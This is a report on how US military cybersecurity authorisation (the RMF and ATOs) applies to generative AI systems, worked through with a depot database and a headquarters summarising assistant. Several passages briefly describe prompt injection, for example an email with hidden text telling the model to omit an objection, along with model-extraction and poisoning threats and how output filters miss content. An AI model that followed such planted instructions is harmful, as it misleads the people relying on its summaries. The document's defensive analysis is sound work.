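# Applying military cybersecurity authorisation frameworks to generative AI systems

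## How a military computer system gets permission to operate

An authorisation to operate (ATO) is a senior official's formal decision that a computer system's remaining security risk is acceptable and that people may use the system. Armed forces seek an ATO before a system enters service. They developed the practice for conventional software, such as payroll, network and weapon-control systems, and now apply it to generative AI, which produces new text, images or computer code using patterns learned from a very large set of examples. The United States has published more of its rules than most countries have. Its defence ministry is the Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since September 2025.

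Most of the American rules are in two Department of Defense (DoD) instructions. The first, *Cybersecurity* (Instruction 8500.01, 2014, last amended in 2019), covers any information technology that receives, processes, stores, displays or transmits DoD information. Every such system, even a computer with no network connection, needs a security rating, safeguards to match the rating, and an authorisation. Nobody, including ordinary users, may put software on DoD equipment without approval from the authorising official or that official's representative.

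The second instruction, the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (Instruction 8510.01, 2022), sets out the procedure. The Risk Management Framework (RMF) has seven steps, which DoD adopted from *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, a guideline by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, DoD announced a five-phase successor, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC). However, a chart in DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct* spreads the same seven steps over the new phases, and the *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, maintained by the DoD information centre CSIAC, lists no replacement for either instruction up to the end of April 2026.

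### Who does what

The head of each DoD component (such as a military service, agency or command) appoints an owner for every system. The system owner describes the system, determines its security rating, chooses and installs the safeguards, and keeps the written security plan up to date. If a programme manager is buying or building the system, that person does much of the daily work.

The security control assessor checks the owner's work. A component's chief information security officer holds this role by default and may formally delegate it. For each system, the authorising official chooses the assessor, makes sure the assessor is independent enough, and approves the assessment plan.

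The authorising official then makes the decision and is accountable for it. Only a US citizen in government service can hold the post, and Instruction 8510.01 also requires training and expertise in the technology the system uses. This requirement is harder to meet when the technology is new. The official may delegate most tasks to a representative, but not the decision.

DoD wants authorising officials to come from the senior leadership of the organisations that need the system, not only from the information technology office, so that one person has to weigh security against the mission. An official who wants the system may judge its risks too leniently, and two provisions guard against this. The component's security chief, not the authorising official, is responsible for the quality of assessments. The component's chief information officer must also review any authorisation of a system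 whose risk is "High" or "Very High", and record agreement or disagreement, before the authorising official can issue it.

### From preparation to assessment, with a records database

Suppose an army depot wants a database of vehicle maintenance records. The first step, *prepare*, accounts for 18 of the RMF's 47 tasks. Much of it happens above the level of any one system, where the component decides how much risk it will tolerate and identifies safeguards that many systems can share, such as the guards at the depot gate. For the database, the authorising official sets the authorisation boundary, which defines everything the decision will cover. The boundary might include the database server, the web page that mechanics use and the backup copies, but not the depot's network, which has its own authorisation.

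In the second step, *categorise*, the owner lists the kinds of information in the system. The people responsible for each kind rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality (the wrong people read it), integrity (someone alters it improperly) or availability (users cannot get at it when they need it). Under the federal standard behind the scale, low means limited harm, moderate means serious harm, and high means severe or catastrophic harm. The depot's ratings might look like this:

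| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle maintenance histories | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Mechanics' personal details | Moderate | Low | Low |
| The system as a whole | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The histories are rated moderate for integrity because a false entry could send a truck out with bad brakes. Availability is rated low because the mechanics can work on paper if the database goes down for a day. The personal details are controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that is not classified but still needs protection. Instruction 8500.01 requires at least a moderate confidentiality rating for any system that processes CUI. The bottom row takes the highest rating in each column, which gives moderate-moderate-low (M-M-L).

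DoD keeps the three ratings separate, while civilian agencies use only the highest. DoD's rule comes from *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), a standard that the interagency Committee on National Security Systems wrote for systems serving intelligence, military command and similar purposes. DoD applies it to its other systems as well. For example, a system that holds nothing secret but has to stay up would be rated L-L-H. A civilian agency would treat it as a high system throughout and would have to restrict administrators' use of commands over the network. The committee's standard applies that restriction to systems rated high for confidentiality or integrity, so the military owner of an L-L-H system starts without it.

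The third step, *select*, turns the ratings into a list of security controls, the numbered safeguards in a NIST catalogue. Control AC-2 (account management) applies to the depot database, as it does at any level of confidentiality or integrity, and requires among other things a review of all accounts at least every quarter. Because the database rates moderate, an extension of that control, AC-2(3), also applies. It requires the owner to disable accounts within 72 hours once they have expired or gone unused for 90 days. Some controls are on the military list because the committee that compiled it assumes worse conditions than NIST does. For example, AC-5 (separation of duties) keeps any one person from holding too much power over a system. NIST requires it only at moderate and above, but the committee requires it even at low because it assumes that national security organisations have insiders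 who mean harm. The committee also assumes that skilled, persistent attackers may already be inside the network.

Few systems fit the standard list of controls exactly, so the owner tailors it. The owner may remove a control if the risk it addresses does not exist, but not because money or staff are short. For example, a stand-alone computer does not need rules on remote access. The owner also may not change the system's rating to get a shorter list. If the owner cannot install a control that applies, another safeguard may compensate for it. Otherwise, the gap and its risk are recorded. The authorising official approves the resulting security plan.

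The fourth step, *implement*, is to install the controls and correct the plan wherever the result differs from what the owner intended. In the fifth, *assess*, the assessor checks whether each control is in place, works as intended and has the desired effect. The assessor can also use results from earlier assessments and from the developers' own tests. For example, the assessor of the depot database might find that nobody reads the log of who changed which record, and that the module that prints reports has a known flaw that the manufacturer has promised to repair in three months.

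### The decision and the repairs still to come

The owner can deal with the unread log within a week by assigning someone to read it. The faulty module has to go into the plan of action and milestones, which lists known security weaknesses and the dates by which the owner must fix them. A useful entry would name the weakness, the person responsible, the interim precautions (perhaps switching the module off for most users) and the repair date. The programme manager finds the resources, and the authorising official follows progress. The plan lets an official approve an imperfect system while keeping track of its weaknesses, but it only works if someone enforces the dates.

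For the sixth step, *authorise*, the owner assembles a package with the security plan, the assessor's report and all plans of action and milestones; the official's written decision completes it. The official determines how much risk remains and whether it is acceptable, to the organisation and also to individuals, other agencies and the nation. DoD gives its formal definitions of the possible decisions on a website that is closed to the public, but Instruction 8510.01 names them, and their outlines are plain enough:

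- An ATO lets the system run.
- An ATO with conditions lets it run on stated terms. The depot might have to keep the reporting module off until the repair arrives.
- A denial keeps the system out of service. It also stops a system that is already running, since components may operate only systems with a current ATO.
- An interim authorisation to test allows trials but not normal use.

The seventh step, *monitor*, continues for the life of the system. The owner reports changes to the system and its surroundings, the assessor keeps testing the controls, and the programme manager oversees a review at least once a year. After a significant modification, the owner returns to the earlier steps. The authorising official may downgrade or revoke the authorisation at any time if the risk changes.

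### What a generative AI system is made of

DoD does not exempt generative AI from this process. The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) puts AI systems through the ordinary RMF, with some extra attention to AI-specific risks. Under the guide, if scans find serious problems that nobody can fix before deployment, the authorising official must either refuse authorisation or justify going ahead in a plan of action and milestones. *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a self-assessment from DoD's Chief Digital & Artificial Intelligence Office, asks AI teams who their authorising official is.

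Suppose the depot adds an assistant to its database, so that a mechanic can type "has this truck had brake trouble before?" and get an answer in sentences. The assistant uses a language model, which is a file of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. A large model has billions of them. A program converts the incoming text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every fragment of text that could come next. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

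The other parts determine what text goes into the model and what happens to the text that comes out. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation ("answer only questions about vehicle maintenance"). Retrieved documents are relevant records that a search program finds and adds to the input with the mechanic's question, because the weights contain nothing about this depot's trucks. Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that inspect the input or the answer and block what the operator has forbidden. Tools let the system do things such as order a spare part. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries it out. An agent is a model that can take actions because it has tools and accounts of its own.

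All of this runs on a host, either the depot's own servers or a cloud company's, with user accounts, logs and network connections. The Tailoring Guide calls the host and the security functions around the model the "infrastructure layer". That layer needs the usual authorisation, while the model counts as a component and goes through Assess Only, a DoD route that ends in a security assessment but no separate authorisation.

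### Where the process strains

Much of the depot assistant is conventional software, and an assessor can treat its accounts, servers and logs like those of any other system. The model is harder to assess, for four reasons.

The assistant's outputs vary, whereas an assessor who sends the same query to the database twice expects the same rows back. The assistant normally picks each fragment of text by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and a wrong one the next. Operators can turn the random draw off, but small numerical differences between runs on a busy server can still change the text. A single successful check therefore proves little. If the assistant gives out a mechanic's home address once in every thousand attempts, an assessor who tries a hundred times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it.

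The model also receives instructions and data in the same text. A well-built database keeps commands separate from contents, so if someone types "delete all records" into the notes on a truck, the database only stores the words. In the assistant, the system prompt, the mechanic's question and the retrieved notes reach the model as one continuous text, and the model may follow a sentence in the notes as if it were an instruction. Deliberately planting such a sentence is called prompt injection. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, which often works, but this is a learned tendency and not a strict separation like the database's.

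An assessor can read a conventional program's source code, or run a scanner over it, and find the line that checks the password. The code that runs a language model is short and nearly the same for models that behave quite differently, because the behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights. Nobody can read through the weights and find, for example, a rule about home addresses. Researchers can trace some behaviour to patterns inside a model, but they cannot yet give an assessor a full list of what it will do, so the assessor learns very little about the model's answers from a clean scan of the code.

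Finally, the makers of commercial models release new versions several times a year and retire old ones, and a customer who reaches the model over a network may have little say in the timing. When the depot's database is repaired, the manufacturer can list the functions affected, but a new version of a model can change every answer the assistant gives even though the depot's own software stays the same. The Tailoring Guide accepts that AI systems may keep changing while in operation, through new training data, additional models or a different technical approach, but the authorising official's decision was about the model that the assessor tested.

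## What is authorised when a language model is added to a system

Under DoD's Tailoring Guide, the authorising official authorises a system that contains a language model, not the model itself. The model comes with a file of security evidence.

### Why a model counts as a component

The rule was already in Instruction 8510.01, which predates the guide and does not require an ATO for "technologies below the system level", such as components, hardware, software and external services. Under Assess Only, they are checked against security requirements, and the results go to whoever authorises the system that will contain them.

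Under the Department of the Army's *Risk Management Framework Entrance Criteria Guidance* (2025), a payroll application or an office network, for example, needs an ATO, while commercial and open-source programs below the system level go through Assess Only. A modem or a power supply that processes no information needs neither, but staff vet it for supply-chain risk and add it through the host system's change process. An application counts as a system in its own right when its complexity and the information in it call for special management oversight.

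The Army's examples include no AI models, but a language model resembles the open-source program more than the payroll application, because its weights do nothing until a host supplies computing power, users and text. Once an assistant built around the model has its own document store and user accounts, it looks much more like the payroll application, and its owner cannot treat it as a component.

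For models, DoD prescribes a form of Assess Only called Assess and Incorporate. The full procedure is on DoD's restricted website, but the guide outlines it. The team that develops or acquires the model works out which security requirements apply and tests the model against them. It checks that nobody has tampered with the files, reviews the code and scans for known vulnerabilities. If a scan of the host or the application finds a serious flaw, administrators repair it and the team retests the model, because a repair to the surrounding software can change how the model runs. The team adds its results and a recommended security rating to the host system's security package. A security control assessor reviews the package before the authorising official decides.

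The evidence should cover the model's source and training background, scan results, security tests and wider performance tests. DoD also asks for change records and a software bill of materials, which lists a product's software components.

Much of the guide is advice. DoD describes the content as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets its components adjust it. DoD does not apply the guide retroactively to systems already in operation, although it wants components to use it in their annual reviews. The binding rules are in Instruction 8510.01.

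DoD has since made the guide compulsory for some AI tools that its teams use to write software. The Department of War instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September 2026, governs these tools. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams writing proprietary software may use only AI services that meet the Tailoring Guide's requirements and have formal cybersecurity approval. They must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

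### Five kinds of host

DoD distinguishes five places where a model might run. In all five, the model goes through Assess Only, and the evidence about it goes into the authorisation package of something other than the model.

| Host | What needs authorisation | Additional rules | Where the model's evidence goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-premises server | The server and its software | None | The server's package |
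| Cloud | The cloud infrastructure layer | DoD's cloud security requirements | The cloud infrastructure layer's package |
| Hybrid cloud | The whole mixed environment | Cloud security requirements, and a separate authorisation for links to public services | The infrastructure layer's package |
| Weapon system | The weapon system | Security requirements for control systems, and the directive on autonomy in weapons | The weapon system's package |
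| Edge device | The device, or the larger system it belongs to | None | Whichever package covers the device |

An organisation that runs a language model on its own server has to apply the full RMF to everything from the operating system to physical security. If it uses a cloud service, the provider has already secured much of this, and the organisation's official authorises its use of the service.

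A hybrid cloud mixes the two, or joins several clouds. The authorising official is responsible for the packages for the whole environment. If it includes public cloud services, the official will generally also need an "Enterprise to Public" authorisation, which the organisation that wants the service has to request. The owner should find out early where the model runs, since the documents may be on a server in the building while the model that processes them is in a company's data centre.

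For a weapon system, including an autonomous vehicle, the team follows the ordinary RMF and a set of security requirements for control systems. DoD's directive on autonomy in weapons also applies, and a weapon that passes its security review could still fail under the directive.

An edge device, such as a rugged tablet, does its computing in the field. If the tablet has its own authorisation, the evidence for a translation model running on it goes into the tablet's package. If the tablet instead went through Assess Only as part of a brigade's network, the model's evidence goes into the network's package. The official who authorises the network may never have seen the tablet or the model's translations.

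### When a new model needs a new decision

Adding a model to an already authorised system will "typically not require a new system authorization", according to DoD. The cybersecurity team still has to put the model through Assess Only, run vulnerability and code scans, and determine that the model does not bring unacceptable risk. If the system's risk posture has changed, it should get a new authorisation. The authorising official makes the final decision on whether it needs one.

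That leaves a lot to the official's judgement, because almost any new model changes the risk a little. Suppose the depot's assistant already uses a small model to block off-topic questions, and the owner swaps it for a newer one that does the same job. Few officials would reopen the authorisation for that. Adding the assistant itself to the old maintenance database is a bigger change, because users can now type free text, the system writes new text, and the answers may include mechanics' personal details. An official who treated that as a routine addition would be following the guide's wording but would struggle to defend the decision.

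Some teams will seek authorisation with steps missing or too little evidence. DoD does not bar them outright, but they must record the gaps in a plan of action and milestones, and the authorising official should grant them no more than an ATO with conditions.

### Inherited controls, outside connections and combined data

Under control inheritance, a safeguard that the host provides can also count for the component inside it, so a model does not need its own guards and passwords. The model benefits when a cloud company guards its buildings and encrypts its disks, and when the organisation's software checks each user's identity card. In the guide's control tables, DoD assigns physical access control only to the infrastructure layer.

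Weaknesses pass down the same way, and one purpose of tracking inheritance is to show the model's developers the host's known flaws so they can plan for them. Risk also passes upward, from a part to the whole system. Instruction 8510.01 requires programmes to rate a system's risk by the most severe threat to any one of its parts, so well-secured servers cannot offset a risky model in the rating.

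The safeguards a model inherits from its host system control who can reach the model and what data can leave the system. They have little effect on whether the model produces false statements or follows instructions planted in a document that an authorised user has opened.

If an AI system exchanges data with a system outside its authorisation boundary, DoD requires an interconnection security agreement. This sets out the link's technical requirements and the controls that protect it, and includes a diagram and a signature line. DoD requires the agreement partly because network defenders might otherwise mistake the AI system's activity for an attack. For example, an assistant that opens several thousand messages in an hour produces traffic much like that of someone stealing data.

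The last complication is that a language model can combine information that used to be separate. An office's leave calendar, fuel order and hotel booking may not be especially sensitive alone, but a summary of all three could reveal when a unit is leaving and where it is going. Human analysts can also make these connections, but it takes them time and they usually know they are doing it. An assistant can do it in a few seconds for a user who only asked what was happening next month and may not realise that the answer is sensitive.

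DoD therefore recommends that owners consider an AI system's outputs as well as its inputs when they rate it, and that they repeat the review at least at every reauthorisation. Data owners and the authorities who decide what is classified should help plan these reviews. The authorising official decides whether to change the rating.

### A staff assistant on an IL5 cloud

Suppose a headquarters of 300 people wants an assistant that summarises staff documents. When a user asks what the staff has decided about the autumn exercise, the software searches a document store, sends the relevant passages and the question to a language model, and shows the user a summary. It can also read the user's mailbox through a mail connector, but it cannot send messages. The assistant runs on a cloud at Impact Level 5 (IL5), a US Department of Defense (DoD) level for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified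 information. GenAI.mil, DoD's own generative AI service for its staff, also started at IL5. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which launched it, describes its tools as certified safe for controlled unclassified information (CUI).

The authorisation boundary includes the web page, the program that assembles the model's input, the document store, the search index, the filters, the logs, and the mail connector and the account it uses. The search index holds fragments of the documents or data derived from them, so it needs the same protection as the documents, and anyone who deletes a document from the store has to delete it from the index too.

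The mail system is outside the authorisation boundary and has its own authorisation and authorising official, so the headquarters needs an interconnection agreement with the mail system's owner. The cloud company's data centres and basic services are also outside the boundary, and the assistant inherits many of their controls.

If the headquarters runs a copy of the weights in its own part of the cloud, the model is a component inside the system's boundary. If the headquarters instead sends each question to a company's model service, the model is an external service outside it. Instruction 8510.01 also places external services below the system level, so Assess Only applies either way. But with a company's service, passages from staff papers cross the boundary with every question, and much of the evidence about the model has to come from the supplier.

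Next come the ratings. They might look like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff papers and exercise plans | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Mail | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Leave and travel details | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Questions, summaries and logs | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| The system as a whole | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The rating for questions, summaries and logs is the most doubtful. The owner has guessed that summaries should be rated like the papers they come from, but nobody has yet seen what the assistant produces when it combines the papers, the mail and the leave calendar. A careful owner would have someone read a sample of summaries during testing, with a classification authority available to consult. If the combined information is more damaging than any single document, the rating goes up and more controls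 apply. If it is classified, the assistant cannot stay on an IL5 cloud. It may be cheaper to deny the assistant access to the leave calendar.

The package that goes to the official would then contain:

- the security plan, with the boundary, the ratings, the controls, the inherited controls and the reasons for any departure from the standard list;
- the assessor's report on the host system;
- the model's evidence from Assess Only, which covers its supplier and contract documents, training background, bill of materials, scans, test results and record of changes;
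- the signed agreement with the owner of the mail system;
- the plans of action and milestones, perhaps with an entry for an outdated software library in the mail connector.

Suppose that the test results record, among much else, that about one summary in twenty credits a decision to the wrong person.

### Who answers for the wrong summaries

DoD addresses this in one sentence of the Tailoring Guide. Authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", but performance figures should inform their risk decisions. An official should therefore consider an error rate of one summary in twenty, but has no duty to take any particular action on it. The guide sets no error rate at which an official should refuse authorisation.

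This makes some sense, because an authorising official judges security risk, and how accurate a summary has to be depends on who will use it and for what. But security and performance are hard to separate, and the guide does not always separate them. DoD lists bias, drift and degradation among the threats that models face in service, and it writes that managing cybersecurity risk requires models "to function as expected and designed", which reads like a performance requirement.

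The security ratings do not reflect this problem either. When the assistant's summary credits a decision to the wrong colonel, the original paper is unchanged, so its integrity is usually considered intact. But an officer who reads only the summary is no better off than if someone had altered the paper.

If the assistant leaves the main objection out of a summary, the model may have missed it, or an attacker may have sent an email with hidden text telling the model to omit it. The user sees the same summary either way. The authorising official is responsible for the risk of the attack but not of the mistake, and may be unable to tell from the output which one occurred.

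Other people are responsible for performance, starting with the testers. DoD expects the team that prepares a model to test it rigorously and confirm that it performs within accepted limits. The Department of War's software instruction divides the policy for such tests between two offices. The Under Secretary for research and engineering covers testing during development and guidance on building AI into software. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation covers trials under realistic conditions and reports independently on the systems that the office oversees, which are unlikely to include an assistant for 300 people.

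Testers report their results, but someone else decides whether those results are good enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes much of DoD's AI evaluation as ad hoc or led by vendors. The federation, a policy research group, wants DoD to run its own tests on military tasks, set standard safety thresholds for purchases, and keep testing models after buying them.

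The Responsible AI Toolkit is an online set of tools and assessments for teams building and running AI systems, first issued in 2023 by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Tailoring Guide refers readers to it for performance expectations, for the people who should be involved, and for who is accountable when a model needs retraining. The *EDD RAI Compliance Brief*, a document about a military software training method, also lists a version of the toolkit for generative AI dated December 2024. The Tailoring Guide's July 2025 text does not set standards for how often to check performance or thresholds for how well a model must do. It says these "will likely need to be established" by the CDAO and system owners.

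The toolkit's standing has also become less certain. The Department of War (2026) issued a new *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 9 January 2026, and Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy set out to remove "blockers", including "responsible AI", and had a section redefining that term. The toolkit may remain in use, since the online library of the DoD Chief Information Officer (CIO) still listed the Tailoring Guide in mid-2026, and the guide instructs users to read the two together. But a team that has to choose between delivering on time and completing a responsible AI assessment now has good reason to think its leaders would prefer on-time delivery.

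A section of the annual defence act passed by Congress, archived as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), requires a cross-functional team under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing and documentation requirements, ethical principles, security requirements and a way to reuse assessments by other agencies. The team must also decide how demanding an assessment should be for a given use and create a process for approving uses. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the Officer's office has since changed its name, with its existing programmes unaffected.

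The law set deadlines of 1 June 2026 for creating the team and 1 June 2027 for the framework, so for now an authorising official has no section 1533 standard to apply. DoD must finish assessing its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. The team closes at the end of 2030, when another part of DoD takes over its duties.

The compulsory assessments will also leave out many systems. To count as major, an AI system must be tied to an information system that is rated high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. It must also support military operations or DoD's own functions, and have at least 500 users a year. The staff assistant probably meets the harm requirement, since a moderate rating means serious harm, but its 300 users are too few.

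GenAI.mil is clearly large enough, with 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026). That is about one agent for every 17 users, so most agents probably have far fewer than 500 users. It is unclear under the act whether each agent is a separate system or whether assessing the platform covers them all. The team's guidelines for evaluating models and approving uses could still apply to small systems, but only major systems must be assessed.

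In the headquarters example, the testers have reported the assistant's error rate, and the toolkit may have helped the team to record it. Section 1533 does not oblige anyone to assess the assistant, but the authorising official may take the errors into account. Instruction 8510.01 requires officials to warn operators about remaining risks, but it is a cybersecurity instruction, and it is doubtful whether a wrong name in a summary counts as such a risk. In practice, the decision falls to whoever runs the headquarters.

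This may matter less than it seems, because DoD prefers to choose authorising officials from the leadership of the organisations that use the systems. The official who signs may well be the chief of staff, who will hear about it when the wrong colonel is blamed. But the chief of staff is accountable in this way because of their other job, and an official from the information technology office would not be.

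### Whether a model should have its own authorisation

The main argument for the present arrangement is that a model has no fixed level of risk. The same weights might summarise newspaper articles for a public affairs office or read a general's mail. An official who authorised the model by itself would have to assume a use for it. Assuming a harmless use would make the authorisation worthless to the general's staff, while assuming a dangerous one would impose pointless restrictions on the public affairs office. The official who authorises the host system can judge its actual users, data and connections.

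The arrangement also allows reuse. DoD wants developers to keep models in a secure catalogue where other organisations can find them. Under reciprocity, where one organisation accepts another's security assessment, an official with a new use for a model can start from the existing evidence and check whether it fits that use. One official also remains accountable for the whole system. If two people had to sign, each could assume the other had examined the difficult part.

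Requiring another full authorisation for each model would also slow deployment. CSET's *Outpaced* (2026), a report from a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, calls the ATO process a major barrier to getting secure systems to the armed forces quickly, despite decades of attempted reform. Further delay would make it harder to meet the "model parity" requirement in the January 2026 strategy, which aims to give DoD users new commercial models within 30 days of their public release (Courtney, 2026, *The AI Acquisition Nexus*).

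The first objection to treating the model as a "component" is that it is the part of the system an assessor can check least, yet it determines most of what the assistant does. An Assess Only review can document in detail the origin of the weights, the code around them and the absence of known vulnerabilities, but include rather little about what the model will write. DoD concedes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much cybersecurity evidence is enough. One organisation may therefore test a model for weeks while another only runs a scanner over it, and both will have completed Assess Only. This also weakens the argument for reusing assessments, because the next official inherits whatever the first organisation chose to do.

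Another objection is that no authorising official weighs the total risk of a model used in many systems. If 400 systems use the same model, a flaw discovered in it affects all 400 at once, but each official has weighed the risk to only one system. DoD's Information Security Risk Management Committee looks at risk across the whole department. Under Instruction 8510.01, if the committee accepts a system's risk on behalf of the department, the receiving organisation may not refuse on its own judgement to deploy the system. But that power also applies to systems rather than models. The section 1533 team comes closest to being a body that would look at models across DoD, and its framework could in principle fill this gap.

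The objections are good on balance, but a separate ATO for each model would be a poor remedy, because another official would be signing off on much the same evidence. The headquarters lacks an agreed standard for how the assistant should behave in its particular job, and a person who has to act if it falls short. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) suggests a way to set the standard. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive and unintended behaviour, proposes that DoD run such tests within its existing test programmes and compare the results with failure rates set beforehand in the test plan. The same method would work for ordinary mistakes.

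An authorising official could already do something similar by issuing an ATO with conditions. For the staff assistant, the conditions might be that every summary links to the passages it came from, and that the owner checks 200 summaries a month against the originals and switches the assistant off if the error rate exceeds an agreed figure. The Tailoring Guide permits such conditions but does not require them, so an official who sees from the test results that one summary in twenty contains an error can still sign without them.

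## Translating security controls to a generative model

Before the authorising official can approve the headquarters' staff assistant, the assessor has to decide which security controls to test on the model and which on its host. DoD's suggestions are in Appendix B of the Tailoring Guide. DoD published the guide in July 2024 but did not add the controls for assessing models until the second version, a year later.

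### How Appendix B works

The appendix covers four phases in the life of an AI system: design, development, deployment and monitoring. For each phase, the Department of Defense lists threats and controls. Most of the threats come from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, compiles it from real attacks and from demonstrations by security researchers.

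The deployment list names 23 threats, including copying a model by querying it many times, flooding it with junk data, sending it expensive queries to run up the owner's bill, and "injection attacks". DoD addresses all 23 in a single paragraph, which tells organisations to secure the system's environment through configuration control, identification, encryption, contingency planning, scanning and monitoring. A table of about 120 controls follows, marking whether each applies to the infrastructure layer, the model or both.

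DoD does not link particular threats to particular controls. A system owner worried about prompt injection can see that DoD regards it as a threat and that the table includes input validation and output filtering, but must still work out whether either would help. DoD calls the appendix "a reasonable starting point" and lets each organisation choose the controls that are appropriate and feasible. The controls required by the system's security rating apply regardless.

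In 2024, DoD's chief information security officer, David McKeown, told Federal News Network that his office's AI controls were less prescriptive than others and "a little bit more vague", but said they were a start.

The two columns are also hard to interpret in places. In the deployment table, DoD assigns password management and multifactor login to the model rather than the infrastructure layer. A file of weights has no password, so DoD presumably means the accounts through which people reach the model. In the development table, the model column includes all 33 extensions of a control on sound engineering principles, one of which is "reduced complexity". It is unclear what that would require of a network with billions of weights, and an organisation that buys a finished model has no influence over its complexity.

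### Eight controls applied to the staff assistant

The table below takes eight controls and suggests a check for each on the staff assistant.

| Control | Phase and column in Appendix B | A possible check | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Development and deployment; both columns | Try to send mail from the assistant's account | Directly |
| SI-7, integrity | Development; both columns | Alter a copy of the weights and see whether the host loads it | Directly |
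| AC-4, information flow | Development and deployment; both columns | Ask the same question from two accounts with different access rights | With reinterpretation |
| CM-3, change control | Development; both columns | Look for a dated approval of the current system prompt | With reinterpretation |
| SI-15, output filtering | Development and deployment; both columns | Count the planted home addresses that get past the filter | With reinterpretation |
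| SR-4, provenance | Design; model only | Trace the weights from the supplier to the server | With reinterpretation |
| SA-11(1), static code analysis | Development; both columns | Scan the code that loads and runs the model | No clear test of the model |
| SC-24, fail in known state | Development and deployment; model only | Stop the filter and see whether the assistant still answers | No clear test of the model |

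### Controls that carry over directly

Least privilege means that every user and program gets only the access its task requires. A language model can read data and take actions only through accounts that the host controls. In a discussion draft on predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts rather than writes, NIST (2026) suggests giving each training process, model service and monitoring program its own identity, and restricting service accounts to specific datasets, model files and computing resources. The staff assistant's mail connector can read mail but not send it, so the assistant cannot send mail whatever text the model produces. The same principle applies to agents, but it is harder to apply because they need wider permissions.

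Integrity checking is fairly simple to apply to a model's weights. The supplier computes a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and the host computes it again before loading the weights. If the two hashes differ, the host refuses the file. The check gives a clear pass or fail, which assessors rarely get when they test a language model's behaviour.

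However, a matching fingerprint only shows that the file is the one the supplier issued. If somebody corrupted the training data, the fingerprint of the resulting model will still match. If the headquarters uses a company's model service, it never holds the file, so it cannot check the fingerprint and has to rely on the supplier's assurance.

DoD lists SI-7 and CM-3 for development but not for deployment, which is odd because people can tamper with a model or change it carelessly after it enters service. The omission probably does little harm, since NIST's standard list for a moderate-rated system includes both controls, but an owner who treated the deployment table as complete would miss them.

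### Controls that need a new meaning

Information flow control governs where information may move. In the assistant, the critical movement is from the document store to the model. If the search program runs under a single account with broad access, it can fetch a passage from a document the user may not open, and the model will summarise it for them. Conventional software can prevent this by limiting each search to the documents the user may read.

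Controls that rely on sensitivity labels do not work inside a generative model. If the input combines passages from a public notice and a restricted exercise plan, the model processes them as one text, and no label shows which words of the answer came from which document. The workable translation is to give the whole answer the sensitivity level of the most sensitive passage in the input. This will often overstate an answer's sensitivity, and it misses cases where several harmless passages become sensitive when combined.

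*SAFE-AI*, a MITRE report on securing systems that contain AI (Kressel, Perrella et al., 2025), advises teams that train a model further on their own papers to treat the altered model as sensitive information, because someone might extract the papers by questioning it. A model that runs locally and does not change after reading sensitive text retains none of it. The assistant's weights can therefore stay at their original sensitivity as long as nobody trains them on the text it processes, but its logs cannot.

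Under change control, someone reviews, approves and records each change to a system. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a change. Rewording an on-screen instruction is trivial in conventional software, but changing the assistant's system prompt from "list the decisions and any objections" to "list the main points" could remove the objections from every summary. NIST's draft warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour. The owner therefore has to control the system prompt, the model version, the filter settings, the search settings and the randomness of the model's word choice. The reviewer also needs a fixed set of test questions to run before and after each change, and an agreed limit on how much the answers may differ.

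Output filtering has changed more than the other three. NIST's control requires a check that a program's output matches the expected content. For example, if a payroll query for one person returns 4,000 rows, the filter can block the result. Nobody can specify in advance what a summary should contain, so a filter for the assistant looks for forbidden content instead, such as identity numbers, classification markings or home addresses. Some filters match patterns, and others use a second model to judge the output.

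The test result is then a pair of error rates. Suppose the assessor runs the filter on 1,000 summaries, 50 of which contain a home address. The filter stops 45 of the 50, missing 10 per cent, and wrongly blocks 19 of the other 950, or 2 per cent. Tightening it would let fewer addresses through but block more harmless summaries. The control catalogue does not set an acceptable rate for either error, so the owner has to propose both rates and the authorising official has to agree to them.

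Provenance is the documented history of a component: who made it, from what, and who has held it since. For model weights, ordinary paperwork can show who has held them, but the record of the training data is usually inadequate. Kressel and colleagues describe the data behind commercial language models as huge, ill-defined and poorly characterised by vendors. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports that DoD's September 2026 software instruction requires DoD components to assess third-party software for the trustworthiness of its source, its dependencies and possible foreign influence. Such an assessment can establish who supplied a model without establishing what data it was trained on. The sensible reading of SR-4 is to demand a full record of custody and to record gaps in the training history as a risk.

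### Controls with no clear test

A static analysis tool checks a program's code for common flaws without running it. It is worth using on the software around the model, and also on the model file, because some file formats can contain code that runs when a computer opens the file. But the tool will report no flaws in the weights, which are only numbers.

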